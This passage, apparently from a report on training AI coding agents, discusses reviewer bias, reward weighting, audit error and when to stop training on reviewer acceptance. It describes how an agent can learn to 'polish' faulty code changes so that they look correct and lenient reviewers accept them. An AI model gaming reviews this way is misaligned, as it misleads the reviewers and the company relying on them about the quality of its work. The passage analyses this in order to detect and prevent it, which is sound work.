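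An AI reviewer may be especially lenient with its own work. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models favored their own answers when grading open-ended responses. That research didn't test code changes, so the bias may not extend to code review. A company could check by giving its AI reviewer faulty changes from several agents, including one built on the reviewer's model, and comparing a0 for each. Until then, it is safer to use a reviewer from a different developer than the agent's.

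### Combining the signals

A company can give more weight to decisions from reviewers who perform well in the audit. A natural way to do this is to reward each change by the probability that it is correct, given the reviewer and their decision. A change would then earn 0.87 if the strict reviewer accepted it and 0.16 if they rejected it, compared with 0.73 and 0.23 for the lenient reviewer. The strict reviewer's decision therefore changes the reward by 0.71, and the lenient reviewer's by 0.50.

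With equal weights, the agent earns more reward from polishing than from checking when lenient reviewers provide over a third of its reviews. These weights raise that threshold modestly, to about 42%. If the agent can tell which reviewer it will get, the weights don't help, because it can still polish its work for the lenient ones.

The company therefore also needs a rule for when to stop training on acceptance. In our example, polishing overtakes checking when the gap falls below 0.6. For a real agent, the company would have to estimate the threshold from how much the agent can gain by polishing. It should probably be well above zero, the point at which learning stops when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AI judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a model worse than it was before training, while those with at least 92% improved it. On our example's mix of changes,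 the strict reviewer is right 86% of the time and the lenient one 74%.

The rule also has to allow for error in the audit. With 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, a measured gap of 0.7 means the true gap could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. A cautious company would train on acceptance only while the low end of that range stays above its limit, and the strict reviewer would only just qualify. While training on acceptance is paused, the agent could keep learning from hidden tests, expert inspections of randomly chosen changes and, more slowly, later outcomes. Reviewers would continue as usual, so the next audit could show whether the gap had recovered.

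The company should compare versions of the agent over the same weeks, not by acceptance rates from different months. It can assign tasks to the two versions at random, use the same reviewers for both, and hide which version wrote each change. It should also audit faults from each version separately, since a version that has learned to make its mistakes look correct will have a higher a0 even with the same reviewers. If the gap is too small to give a useful correction, the company can ignore the acceptance rates and have experts inspect a random sample from each version.
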